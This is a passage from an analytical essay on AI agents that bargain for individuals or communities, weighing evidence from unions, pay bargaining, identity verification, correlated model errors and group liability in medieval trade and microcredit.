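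Researchers can also follow the same workers into and out of unions. Freeman found that the spread of wages fell when workers entered union jobs and rose when they left, though the effect was smaller than in a simple comparison of union and nonunion workers. Errors in recording union status can make the effect look much smaller than it is. If 30 of 1,000 workers actually change status in a year, and a survey records status wrongly 2 percent of the time, the errors create about 40 false changes. Most of the recorded changes are then false, so the measured effect is less than half the true one. After correcting for such errors, Card still found that unions significantly narrowed the spread of men's pay.

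A change in policy can help too, because workers don't choose when it happens. Farber and colleagues used the 1935 Wagner Act, which legalised union organising, and the Second World War, when the federal government promoted unions at firms with defence contracts. In states that these policies affected more, unions grew faster and inequality fell more. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of households with a union member reduced the income share of the richest tenth by about 6.2 points.

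War production might have reduced inequality in other ways, so Farber and colleagues also checked the Korean War. Many of the same states received defence contracts, but this time without rules that favoured unions. Neither union membership nor inequality changed more in those states than elsewhere. This makes the result more convincing, although they warn against applying it to other periods. The estimate based on the Wagner Act alone was also too imprecise to establish an effect on the richest tenth.

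Highly skilled workers are the most likely to lose from narrower pay differences. If an average household gains 15 percent from a union and each additional year of schooling reduces that gain by four percentage points, someone with four more years of education than average gains nothing. Some of these workers seem to take non-union jobs instead. In a 1993 Canadian study reviewed by Card and colleagues, union workers in highly skilled groups tended to be those who would have earned less than others in their group even without a union.

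But the union doesn't necessarily break up when they leave. Farber and colleagues found that the union income advantage and the narrower spread among members stayed roughly the same while union membership grew and then declined. A skilled worker who dislikes the terms usually has to change jobs to escape them, and may have other reasons to stay.

### Denmark moves pay talks to the firm

Danish evidence can show what happens when bargaining moves from large groups to smaller ones. In *Wage Dispersion and Decentralization of Wage Bargaining*, Dahl, le Maire and Munch (2011) used 1.14 million yearly records of full-time workers from 1992 to 2001. Some sectors set a standard rate for everybody. Others set a minimum that firms could add to. In a third system, firms and their workers settled pay without any central rate. The share of workers in this third system rose from 4 percent in 1993 to 22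 percent in 2004.

In a simple comparison, wages were 6.1 percent higher under firm-level bargaining than under standard rates. When Dahl and colleagues followed workers who stayed in the same job while their bargaining system changed, the difference was 4.7 percent. The full effect took several years to appear.

Firm-level bargaining affected wages unequally. Among otherwise similar workers, it added 3.3 percent near the bottom of the wage distribution (the 5th percentile) and 7.2 percent near the top (the 95th). It added 8.7 percent for people with a long university education, but people with less than three years of work experience earned 7.4 percent less than they would have under standard rates. However, the mixed system with a central minimum and local additions didn't spread wages more than standard rates did. A common minimum may therefore preserve much of the equality of a common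 rate while leaving firms some freedom.

Smaller groups may have got higher pay because local negotiators could claim a share of their own firm's profits. Another possible explanation is that a large union has to consider the harm its demands do to its own members. If higher pay in one firm raises the price of parts for another, a union that represents workers in both has a reason to ask for less. A group agent with members on both sides of an issue might demand less for the same reason.

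Firm-level bargaining in Denmark still took place under collective agreements, so this isn't a comparison between unions and individuals. No sector moved directly from standard rates to firm-level bargaining. Dahl and colleagues also can't fully rule out that changes in technology or trade affected both wages and the choice of system. But their data make it unlikely that the whole difference comes from more able workers choosing firms with local bargaining.

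### When each person negotiates alone

Wisconsin offers a closer comparison with personal agents. Teachers' unions there used to negotiate salary schedules, which typically set pay by seniority and academic degrees. A 2011 law called Act 10 limited union negotiations to base pay. School districts could then set individual salaries without the union's consent, according to Education Next's *Wisconsin's Act 10, Flexible Pay, and the Impact on Teacher Labor Markets* (2023).

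Existing agreements expired at different times across districts. Biasi and Sarsons (2022), in *Flexible Wages, Bargaining, and the Gender Gap*, used this timing to separate the effect of flexible pay from other changes in the state. They found that women's salaries fell relative to the salaries of men with the same credentials, especially among younger teachers. According to a summary in Ravitch's blog post *Study* (2021), men earned about 1 percent more than similar women five years after the agreements expired.

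In a survey, women were less likely to negotiate over pay, especially with a man. Biasi and Sarsons conclude that this explains part of the gender pay gap among teachers. The gap was smaller for teachers who worked under a female principal or superintendent. Differences in ability or in willingness to change jobs didn't explain the gap, and neither did higher demand for male teachers.

Flexible pay may also have had benefits, since Education Next reports that test scores rose in the districts that adopted it. A teacher who earns less than a colleague because she didn't ask for more has good reason to object to the new system, but her pupils may still be better off.

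Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, surveyed 772 German firms and nearly 10,000 full-time workers about individual bargaining and linked the answers to employment records. Most of the firms were willing to negotiate pay with individuals. Workers differed greatly in how they bargained, and these differences contributed to unequal pay within firms. The gender pay gap was three percentage points larger in firms that set pay through individual bargaining.

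The Upjohn Institute, which funded the research, gives a different figure in *Employers negotiating separately with each worker fuels gender pay gap*. Women earned 5 percent less than men at employers that negotiated individually, and there was no gap at the others. The two figures may be adjusted for different factors. These employers may also differ from others in ways that affect women's pay, so the Wisconsin study is better evidence that the bargaining itself matters.

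### Would the gap shrink if an agent did the asking?

A personal agent can ask for a raise on behalf of someone who finds asking awkward. Suppose asking adds 5 percent to someone's pay, and 60 percent of men ask but only 40 percent of women do. Men then gain 3 percent on average and women gain 2 percent. If everyone had an agent that always asked, this one-percentage-point gap would disappear. If the employer kept total spending on raises the same, everyone would gain 2.5 percent, down from 5 percent for the people who used to ask.

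But people still have to tell their agents how much to ask for. If men aimed for 6 percent, women aimed for 4 percent and every agent succeeded, the gap would grow to two points. This is a real risk, because users' asking prices affected results in Anthropic's office market, and users' gender helped predict results in Imas and colleagues' experiment.

An agent could reduce this problem by starting from what similar workers earn instead of what its user expects. Most German workers in the survey by Caldwell and colleagues gave their salary expectations before they received an offer, so an agent that knew the going rate could help early. A union could also publish these rates without negotiating for anyone.

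An agent can do less about unequal treatment. If women get less from male managers only because they avoid negotiating with them, having an agent negotiate for them should help. If some managers also offer women less when they negotiate, the agent will receive the same low offers. Hiding a client's identity might work in an online market, but a school principal knows which teacher the agent represents.

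Other differences would remain even if employers treated everyone fairly. Caldwell and colleagues say in their slides that individual bargaining favours people who have better outside options or know how to use them. An agent can search for other jobs, but it can't make a distant job useful to someone who has to stay near a sick parent. Cheap agents would therefore probably shrink the part of the gap that comes from reluctance to ask. A standard rate also removes differences that come from what people ask for and from their outside options.

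### How far does the comparison with pay go?

Union members may disagree about how to divide pay, but each wants more of it. Members of a value community can want opposite things, as community A's 45 wilderness lovers and 15 dissenters do in the running example. The table shows how many of the 100 star systems are used as each person wishes if each group agent follows its majority and is weighted by its number of members.

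| | Personal agents | Group agents |
|---|---|---|
| A's 45 wilderness lovers | 45 | 60 |
| A's 15 dissenters | 55 | 40 |
| Average in A | 47.5 | 55 |
| Average in B | 55 | 40 |
| Average of all 100 people | 50.5 | 49 |

A's average rises by about 16 percent, which is similar to the wage gain from an American union. But the gap between A's two camps grows from 10 systems to 20, and the dissenters, who were ahead, are now behind. The group agent has increased the spread among its members, while unions usually reduce it.

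A union can negotiate different raises for different members because money is divisible. A's agent negotiates a single number of untouched systems, which applies to all 60 members. That number gives a wilderness lover and a settler very different amounts of what they want, whereas a standard wage gives two workers the same amount of money.

Majority rule also works differently in A than in a union. The middle union member often gains by taking from a few high earners, which makes pay more equal, while the middle member of A gains by using the dissenters' weight against them. Insurance wouldn't do much to protect the dissenters either. Someone who joined A before knowing which side they would take would have a three-in-four chance of gaining 15 systems from the majority mandate and a one-in-four chance of losing 15, and only an extremely cautious person would turn that down.

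Unions' gains also came from a different source than A's. Farber and colleagues estimate that a ten-percentage-point rise in union membership increased labour's share of state income by 3.3 points, so part of unions' gains probably came from business owners. A's gain comes from B's members and A's own dissenters, and the average across all 100 people falls. The evidence that unions made America more equal therefore doesn't show that group agents would make bargains over values more equal.

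Some findings should still carry over. Personal agents would probably get more for people with good alternatives than for people without them. A group agent's effect on inequality in society would depend, as a union's did, on whether its members started out worse off than outsiders. Members who did badly under common terms would tend to leave if they could, so a survey of those who remained would underestimate how many people the terms had hurt.

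The comparison with unions works best when a community bargains over money. Suppose a factory's pollution costs one family $100 a year and another, whose child has asthma, $300. If their group agent wins $400 and divides it equally, the first family gains $100 and the second loses $100, like a highly skilled worker on a standard rate. The agent could avoid this by paying them $100 and $300, but it has no similar way to compensate A's dissenters out of a fixed number of untouched systems.

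## Is it cheaper to verify deals by person or by group?

Before paying one family $100 for pollution and another $300, a factory owner will want evidence that both families exist, that the second has a child with asthma, and that both will drop their objections once paid. Any deal between agents needs similar checks that each agent speaks for the people it claims to represent, that it reports their wishes truthfully, and that everyone keeps to the terms. Group agents often make these checks cheaper because outsiders need to know only a community's totals, which they can estimate from a small sample.

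### Who is behind the agent?

When every personal agent has equal weight, people can gain influence by registering agents for people who don't exist. The 100 agents in the running example leave 45 star systems untouched. If one settler registered 20 extra agents under false names, the settlers would have 75 votes instead of 55, and only 37.5 systems would stay untouched. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. It doesn't work when an agent's weight depends on how much money it spends, because 21 agents that share a bank account can't spend more than one agent could.

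Something similar may already have happened on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) reports that 1.6 million agents registered within days and that nobody could reliably say how many people were behind them. The identity company World claims that a few individuals used many agents there to promote particular crypto tokens, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. World has a reason to stress the problem because it sells a remedy.

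Proof of personhood shows that a distinct human stands behind an account without revealing who it is. World does this by scanning people's irises. Its AgentKit software, launched in March 2026, lets a verified person register one or many agents under a single ID, so a bargaining system could give one person's thousand agents a single vote. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that such proofs don't transfer to the agents, which have no bodies and cost almost nothing to copy, and that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. But with personal agents, only the people behind them need to be distinct.

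Coverage is a more serious problem. World had 18 million sign-ups by March 2026, or about 0.2 percent of humanity, and at least ten countries had banned or investigated it over privacy and data concerns. Businesses seem more willing to use it. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Zoom and several financial firms are adopting its checks to keep bots out. Even a perfect proof of personhood wouldn't show that the person chose the agent's instructions. World offered people cryptocurrency for an iris scan, and someone else could pay them to register agents that ask for whatever the payer wants.

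Group agents weighted by headcount need an honest member count, because 20 invented members are as useful to a community as 20 invented agents are to a settler. Outsiders don't have to check every name, though. If they pick 300 names at random from a long membership roll and all 300 turn out to be real members, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the names are false, since

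0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

People who belong to two communities are harder to detect. Someone has to compare each sampled name with every other community's roll, which is easy only if all the communities use the same system of personal IDs. A rule of one vote per community would make the headcount irrelevant, but communities could then gain votes by splitting, and someone would have to decide which communities were genuine.

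Outsiders also need to know that a group agent has the community's authority. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how a lender might use phone calls, notarised documents, board resolutions or meetings to confirm that someone speaks for a company. An AI agent has no phone number or handwritten signature. It could present a credential signed with a secret cryptographic key, but the lender would need to check the credential against a public registry that doesn't exist yet. For now, a community's human officers could use the existing methods to vouch for its agent. If that cost $500 per agent, checking 1,000 group agents would cost $500,000, while checking a million personal agents would cost $500 million.

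### Interviewing a thousand members instead of a million

Suppose a group agent claims that 75 percent of its million members want wilderness. An auditor can test the claim by interviewing members at random. To have 95 percent confidence of being within a margin e of the true figure, the auditor needs at most

n₀ = 1.96² × 0.25 / e²

interviews, which is about 1,067 for a margin of three percentage points. In a small community of N members, each interview covers a larger part of the whole, so the number falls to

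n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N).

The table shows what this means for a million people if an interview takes ten minutes.

| How the people bargain | Interviews per agent | Interviews in total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One community of 1,000,000 | 1,067 | 1,067 | 178 |
| 1,000 communities of 1,000 | 516 | 516,000 | 86,000 |
| 1,000,000 personal agents | 1 | 1,000,000 | 167,000 |

The auditor therefore needs to interview a far smaller share of a large community than of a small one. Community A has only 60 members and the formula requires 57 interviews, so the auditor might as well interview everyone.

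A margin of three points is accurate enough for most bargains. If a much larger version of A had 60 percent of all the weight and its agent counted every member's wishes equally, a three-point error in measuring A's support for wilderness would change the outcome by only 1.8 systems out of 100.

The comparison with personal agents depends on what the auditor wants to know. If only the total for all million people matters, two interviews in each of the 1,000 small communities are enough, because the errors mostly cancel out, and about 1,067 interviews are enough for the million personal agents. Each agent needs a separate check only if every person wants to be sure that their own agent represents them. Those checks take 167,000 hours in total, but each user can do their own in ten minutes and, unlike an outside auditor, already knows the right answers.

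A sample can't give each dissenter the same assurance. If one member in 1,000 holds a certain view, a community of a million has 1,000 such people, yet a random sample of 1,067 members will miss all of them about 34 percent of the time. Even a sample that includes a few of them can't show whether the agent collected the others' views. The auditor also needs the agent's own records, because an agent may have accurate information about what its members want and still bargain for something else. And if the community draws up the list from which the auditor picks names, it can leave out known troublemakers.

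A group agent could give every member a receipt for their stated wishes and publish a coded list, so members could confirm the total included them. That would protect dissenters much better than a sample would, but a million members would each have to check a receipt.

### Small promises and large ones

Moral trades can be especially hard to monitor. In Ord's deal, a vegetarian gives more to the poor and a poverty donor stops eating meat. If 10,000 pairs made this deal, the donors could easily confirm the payments from records, but the vegetarians would have a harder time checking diets. With separate contracts, each vegetarian wants to know whether her own partner still eats meat, so all 10,000 diets need checking. If two group agents make a single deal, the vegetarians mainly care what share of the donors have given up meat, and a sample of 964 donors can estimate that within three percentage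 points.

But a single donor can now cheat more easily, because one person's hamburgers barely change the total. The donors' community has to watch its own members if it wants to keep its promise. It may do this better than outsiders would, so the group agent could still save money, but part of the apparent saving is just the cost of checking moving from outsiders to the community.

A few large promises also need closer attention than many small ones. If 5 percent of the 10,000 donors cheat, a monitor who inspects only 100 of them at random will find at least one cheat 99.4 percent of the time. If a community makes one large promise and the monitor inspects it with the same 1 percent probability, a breach will almost always go unnoticed. The monitor should therefore inspect nearly every large promise, which is practical because there are few of them.

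Group agents save less when the monitoring is physical. If 45 star systems must stay untouched, someone has to watch all 45, whether one community or 45 separate owners promised to leave them alone. Remote sensors could help, but then people have to trust the sensors. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a research programme plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), includes research into how an agent could verify that a sensor reading is authentic or that a manufacturer followed the process it claims.

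### How ready are the tools?

Standards for identifying agents are still at an early stage. The survey *AI Identity* (2026) describes verifiable credentials, signed records that an agent can show to others without relying on a central identity provider. A draft standard called TRAIL would give organisations and agents different types of identifier, which might help people tell a community's agent from a personal one. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, outlined a possible project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute's cybersecurity centre was still collecting comments in November and had not decided whether to build a demonstration, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

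Attestation is more mature. It uses a hidden key inside secure hardware to prove that a computer is genuine and has loaded specified software, as ARIA explains. This could remove much of the group agent's advantage in auditing. If a million personal agents ran the same program, experts could examine it once, and each agent could then prove automatically that it was running that version. But attestation can't show whether the program understood its user, so people would still have to check what their agents planned to ask for.

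Programmable cryptography can even prove, for example, that an agent added up its members' wishes correctly without revealing any of them. ARIA considers it not yet practical for many applications, whereas secure hardware is already practical but offers weaker guarantees. ARIA recommends hardware for low-stakes deals and cryptography for high-stakes deals that are simple or can tolerate the extra computing. By that standard, a few large deals between group agents could justify cryptography sooner than millions of small deals between individuals.

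ARIA's programme has nearly £50 million for open-source tools, fundamental research and a testing ground called the Arena. ARIA plans to have agents run organisations there in a small economy with real products and payments, while rival teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. It first planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. The programme focuses on helping agents deal with each other securely. It also funds tools that help users express what they want, but it mostly leaves the AI industry to work out how to keep agents faithful to their users.

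### When a million agents make the same mistake

If a group agent misunderstands its members, the mistake affects all of them. Personal agents make separate mistakes, some of which may cancel out. Suppose each of a million agents typically misjudges how much its user cares about wilderness by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the errors are independent, some agents guess too high and others too low, and the average estimate is typically off by only 0.01 points.

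Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same errors, however. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a standard formula for how many independent agents a crowd is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so adding agents soon stops helping.

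| Correlation between errors | Ten agents are worth | A million agents are worth | Typical error of a million agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 points |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 100 | 1 point |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 6.3 points |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8.4 points |

A single group agent as accurate as one per-person agent would typically be off by 10 points. A million copies of one model would be only slightly better, because they would tend to make the same errors. Even a correlation of 0.01 between agents' errors would make a million agents only about as accurate as 100 independent ones.

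The last two correlations in the table are realistic. When Begin and colleagues had language models bet on which of two answers to a question was true, the agents' errors had a correlation of about 0.68 when they used the same model and 0.40 when they used different ones. A market of ten identical agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 percent of the time. Increasing the number of agents to 40 didn't help.

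Much of the correlation came from training models to give the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy.

These were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and many of the questions involved common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations. Personal agents also learn from different users, so their errors about those users could be more independent than their errors about facts. They would still share any tendency to fill gaps with what is typical of a community, and this would repeatedly hurt the same dissenters.

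Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than people might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although some of the models may have seen answers in their training data.

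If one model misreads someone, another might therefore misread them too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to select the best quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if each firm had picked applicants at random. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, but others may have had CVs that most models undervalue.

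Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one AI to audit another. Kim and colleagues found that models overrated the answers of less accurate models because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. Having several auditors vote may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it with the same wrong answer.

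Human interviewers who ask people directly what they want are less likely to share the models' blind spots. They could interview 1,067 members of a large community in 178 hours, but interviewing the users of a million personal agents would take about 80 years of full-time work.

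## Can a group be held liable for its members' bargains?

People can often tell that somebody has broken a deal without knowing who. In the deal between 10,000 vegetarians and 10,000 poverty donors, a survey might suggest that several hundred donors still eat meat. The vegetarians could respond by cutting all their promised gifts to the poor until the donors' community deals with the cheats. This is group liability, in which an outsider penalises a whole group for one member's breach, giving the other members a reason to prevent it.

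### When outsiders catch too few cheats

Suppose a member of a community gains 5 by breaking a promise and pays a penalty of 10 if caught. Outsiders catch a cheat 20 percent of the time, so the expected loss is

0.2 × 10 = 2,

and cheating pays. Fellow members know the person better and catch a cheat 80 percent of the time. The expected loss is then 8, and cheating doesn't pay. Outsiders could also deter cheats by raising the penalty above 25, but many people couldn't pay that much.

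Fellow members still need a reason to catch cheaters. Outsiders may notice a breach much more often than they can trace it to a person. Suppose they notice 90 percent of breaches and charge the community 10 for each one they notice. If all 100 members cheat once, the community can expect a bill of 900. If watching each member costs 1, the community can prevent this for 100. If policing cost more than 900, paying the bill would be cheaper.

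A community that cares about its cheats' gains has less reason to police them. The 100 breaches bring members 500, which reduces the community's net loss from cheating to 400. That is still more than policing costs. But if outsiders noticed only 55 percent of breaches, the expected bill would be 550 and the net loss 50, so letting members cheat would cost less than policing them.

Members may also fail to police each other even when doing so would benefit the community as a whole. A member who watches one neighbour pays 1 and saves the community an expected 9, but her share of the saving is only 0.09. In a group of five, her share would be 1.8, enough to make watching worthwhile. A large community therefore needs somebody, such as a court or the group agent, to police on everyone's behalf.

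### Merchants far from home

Medieval European merchants lent money, ordered goods for later delivery and insured cargo across long distances, although no impartial court had power over all of them. *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, part of a book by the economic historian Avner Greif, attributes this to what he calls the community responsibility system. Many merchants belonged to communes, self-governing towns whose courts could use force locally but favoured their own citizens.

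Suppose a Florentine merchant borrowed £100 in London and didn't repay it. The lender could complain to his own court, which would ask Florence for compensation. If Florence refused, the London court could seize the goods of any Florentine in the city. Florence could escape these claims only by giving up its trade with London. If that trade was worth £2,000 a year, it made sense for the Florentine court to make the borrower pay. A court that cared only about Florentines would treat a foreign lender fairly, because other Florentines would suffer if it didn't.

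The lender only had to know which commune the borrower belonged to, and the communes set up ways for merchants to prove this. He didn't have to know the borrower's history or expect to deal with him again. Communes also outlived their members, so an old merchant on his last voyage could still make a believable promise. Greif's evidence comes mainly from Florence and England. He considers it enough to show that the system was central to European trade, though he sees room for more research elsewhere.

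The system was in decline by the late thirteenth century, at least in the places Greif studied. *On the Social Foundations and Historical Development of Institutions* (Greif, 1997) attributes this partly to communities becoming larger and more diverse, and to more movement between them. These changes would make it harder for members to watch each other and easier to pretend to belong somewhere else. A wealthy merchant with a good name of his own would also resent losing goods because of a stranger's debts.

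Trade had helped towns grow, so the system contributed to its own decline. According to *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, state courts that held individuals responsible gradually replaced the system where political conditions allowed. But Greif notes that it stayed effective long after its formal abolition. Agents that make deals across borders may also lack a court that both sides trust, and group liability could be useful to them until they have one.

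### Policing or retaliation?

Seizing a stranger's goods could also start a feud. In 1996, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin used game theory to describe two ways to keep peace between members of different ethnic groups. In one, everyone expects a dispute between two people to spread to both their groups, and fear of this makes people behave. In the other, which they call in-group policing, people ignore a wrong by a member of the other group because they expect that group to find and punish the culprit. They found examples that seem to fit each pattern.

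A misunderstanding can do far more damage when disputes spiral than under in-group policing. Suppose two communities make 10,000 deals a year and one in 1,000 goes wrong because of a misunderstanding. With in-group policing, about ten people a year face a penalty. If disputes spiral, the first misunderstanding can end cooperation for everyone. Agents that retaliated within milliseconds would make spirals worse, since their users would have no time to explain what had happened.

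The medieval system combined the two patterns. A commune got the first chance to deal with its own member, and foreign courts seized other members' goods only if the commune refused. Two group agents could agree to follow the same order, with a fixed period for investigation and a limit on the penalty.

### What happened when a bank dropped group liability

Microcredit lenders make small loans to people who have little or no collateral, and many require a borrower's group to repay if she doesn't. In *Group versus individual liability*, Giné and Karlan (2014) tested this requirement in two randomised trials with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines.

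In the first trial, the bank removed group liability from 80 of its 169 lending centres on the island of Leyte. A centre typically started with 15 to 30 members, all women with small businesses, who divided into groups of five. Their first loans ranged from about $18 to $90. Under group liability, if a woman missed payments, her group had to cover them, and the rest of the centre was liable only if the group failed to do so. After the change, members of the 80 centres still made their payments at weekly meetings. Researchers often saw women clap when they heard they would no longer be liable for each other.

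Default didn't rise over almost three years. When existing clients' loans fell due, the average unpaid share was about 0.2 percent, and the conversion made no measurable difference. This was also true of loans that women took out before the conversion but had to repay after it. Among clients who joined later, about 13 percent of loans were not fully repaid 30 days after the due date. The conversion may have raised that figure by 2.5 percentage points, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

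Women in converted centres did monitor each other less, and knew less about how often other members had missed payments. Those with weak ties to other members were more likely to have trouble repaying after the conversion. Group liability may have helped keep these women paying, even though it made no difference on average.

The converted centres also attracted more clients. They had about three more active accounts than the others, compared with an average of 15. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that these centres were 13.7 percentage points less likely to close, though this estimate is only marginally significant.

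In the second trial, the bank randomly assigned 124 new villages to group liability, individual liability or a switch to individual liability after the first loan. Default rates were again similar. But loan officers opened centres in 27 of the 43 villages with group liability and in only 41 of the 81 others, partly because they didn't want to lend without guarantors. In the 44 new centres surveyed, officers spent about 90 minutes more per week on meetings and collection in each centre with individual liability. On Leyte, officers didn't spend more time overall on converted centres.

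Giné and Karlan suggest that weekly public payments, the prospect of larger loans and informal help among members may have been enough to keep default low. Value communities could use the same incentives without making members liable for each other. But the bank always knew who had missed a payment, so the trials don't test group liability where it should be most useful, when outsiders can't identify the cheat.

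Group liability can even cause people to break promises they would otherwise keep. Giné and Karlan describe a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which borrowers default because they can't cover the whole group's debt. Suppose five women each owe 20 and value the chance of another loan at 30. If one can't pay, the other four owe 25 each and will pay to keep access to credit. If two can't pay, the other three owe about 33 each and do better to default. The bank then gets nothing, whereas with individual liability it would have received 60.

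Something similar seems to have happened in India after a Muslim organisation issued a fatwa that made Muslims default on their microcredit loans. Borrowers with loans from several groups tended to default in groups with more Muslims, where the other members would have had more to repay. In 80 percent of the groups, members repaid either everything or nothing. Giné and Karlan (2009) point out in an earlier version of their paper that a borrower may also skip a payment she could afford because she expects the others to cover it.

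### Punishing people who kept their promises

The obvious objection to group liability is that it punishes innocent people. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson replies in his article "Collective Sanctions" that the penalty doesn't have to imply guilt. In a passage quoted in *Collective sanctions widely realized*, he says group members might face it because "they are in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals". The law professor George Fletcher, also quoted there, accepts that a group may have a duty to help but denies that this justifies threatening all its members with punishment.

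Levinson's reply works best for small groups. In the earlier example, a member of a group of five has good reason to watch her neighbour because she would pay 1.8 of the expected penalty of 9. If the neighbour cheats anyway, an innocent member loses the same 1.8. In a community of 100 she would lose only 0.09, but she would also have almost no reason to watch anyone, and that incentive was supposed to justify the penalty. A large community can still justify liability if its court or agent polices its members, and it can make the culprit reimburse everyone else.

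Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners and Scapegoats*, complain that the few articles on collective liability mostly praise it for encouraging members to monitor each other, while ignoring its downsides. They find that people who impose collective penalties are often motivated by self-interest or bigotry. Even those who sincerely want to deter wrongdoing tend to discount or ignore the harm to the group they punish. A bargaining system could reduce this danger by having both communities agree on the penalty before anyone knows which of them will face it.

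Some collective penalties deter the culprit directly. A threat to someone's family, for example, can deter that person even if the family can't control them. *Collective sanctions in classical Athens* argues that most collective punishments there had this purpose, and that few aimed to make a group police itself. People who share values may be easy to deter with such penalties because they care about the same outcomes.

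In the running example, suppose the two communities have agreed to leave 60 star systems untouched and settle 40. One of A's wilderness lovers secretly sabotages a settlement, and the system returns to wilderness. As a penalty, B settles two of the systems that A wanted to protect. If B is sure to notice the sabotage, the saboteur gains one untouched system and loses two, so he does better by keeping the promise, even if nobody ever identifies him.

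But the same penalty rewards A's 15 dissenters, who want more settlement, so they would have no reason to report the saboteur. One of them could even sabotage a settlement and let A take the blame, because the dissenters would lose one settled system and gain two. A penalty for a divided community must therefore be something all its members want to avoid, such as a fine.

### People who leave and people who never joined

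A member might cheat, gain 5 and leave before the community finds out. If joining another community costs 2, the member still comes out 3 ahead, and the former neighbours have to cover the loss. A community could guard against this by holding a deposit from each member until all the deals made during their membership have ended. It could also agree with other communities to pass on unpaid penalties. But such rules make it harder to leave, and the right to leave also protects dissenters. A reasonable compromise is to let people withdraw from future promises at any time but keep them liable for past ones.

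Honest members may also leave to avoid paying for others. Suppose 10 of 100 members are careless and cause penalties of 100 a year, which everyone shares equally. Each of the 90 careful members pays 1 a year for penalties they didn't cause. If they leave, the other ten pay 10 each. The careful members could form their own community with strict admission rules, just as safe borrowers prefer groups with other safe borrowers. People with a poor record, or with none, would then struggle to find anyone to vouch for them.

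The case for liability is weakest for people who never chose their group, such as an ethnic group they were born into. Most members of such a group can't expel anyone or investigate a stranger. A similar problem arises for people who share a value but have never organised. Suppose B's agent demanded compensation from everyone who likes wilderness because one wilderness lover broke a promise. Most of them would have had no say in the promise and no way to enforce it. Levinson's argument wouldn't apply to them, so a fair system would limit liability to people who had agreed to it.

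### Can a deposit do the same job?

*The rise and fall of communal responsibility in ancient law* (2004) links the liability of ancient clans to their collective ownership of property. Where a clan owned everything together, a victim could hardly take compensation from one member. People who own money or star systems individually can instead put up a deposit, which Krier's automated escrow could hold.

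If cheating gains g and outsiders trace the cheat with probability p, the deposit D deters cheating when

p × D > g, or D > g/p.

The table shows the deposit at which cheating just stops paying.

| Promise | Gain from cheating | Chance of tracing the cheat | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, poor records | 5 | 20% | 25 |
| Ordinary, good records | 5 | 80% | 6.25 |
| Hard to attribute | 5 | 1% | 500 |
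| Very large | 5,000 | 80% | 6,250 |

A deposit costs something even if nobody cheats, because its owner can't use the money for anything else. At 5 percent a year, a deposit of 25 costs 1.25 a year, slightly more than the 1 it costs to police each member in the earlier example. A deposit of 6.25 costs about 0.31. Better identity checks and sensors therefore weaken the case for group liability, because outsiders no longer depend on what members know about each other.

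Software can hold the money, but somebody still has to decide whether a person broke the promise. An honest person could lose a deposit because of a faulty sensor or a biased arbitrator. Deposits may also explain part of what happened in the Philippines. Green Bank's clients had to build up savings that could cover their debts, and when the bank ended group liability, it moved each group's shared savings into individual accounts. These savings remained a partial substitute for group liability, but the trials didn't measure their effect separately.

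A verifiable record of past behaviour can serve as a deposit. If a good record brings its owner better terms worth 3 a year for the next ten years, the owner has 30 to lose, which is enough to deter cheating in the first row of the table. But in the last year the owner has only 3 to lose, and someone who can start again under a new name has nothing to lose. Newcomers have no record, and those who are poor can't put down an actual deposit instead. A group that knows them could vouch for them, much as borrowers without collateral guarantee each other's loans.

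### Promises too large for one person

Some promises would require a deposit that almost nobody could provide. Suppose someone who owns one star system could seize 50 others by breaking an agreement. Losing their own system wouldn't deter them, even if they were certain to be caught. If their community of 100 people pledged all its systems as security, the culprit would still have only one system to lose, but the other 99 members would have a strong reason to stop the seizure before it happened. If they failed, their pledge could compensate the victims. An insurer with enough money could serve the same purpose if it inspected its customers and charged a premium, and the customers wouldn't need to share any values.

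Someone who promises to leave a system untouched for 1,000 years won't live to keep that promise, and their record will be worthless to them after they die. A trust could hold a deposit for that long, but a later owner might gain more by settling the system than the deposit is worth. A community can keep recruiting people who take over its obligations, much as medieval communes outlasted their merchants, but its later members would be liable for a promise they didn't make. That seems fair if they knew about the promise when they joined, but less so if they were born into the community.

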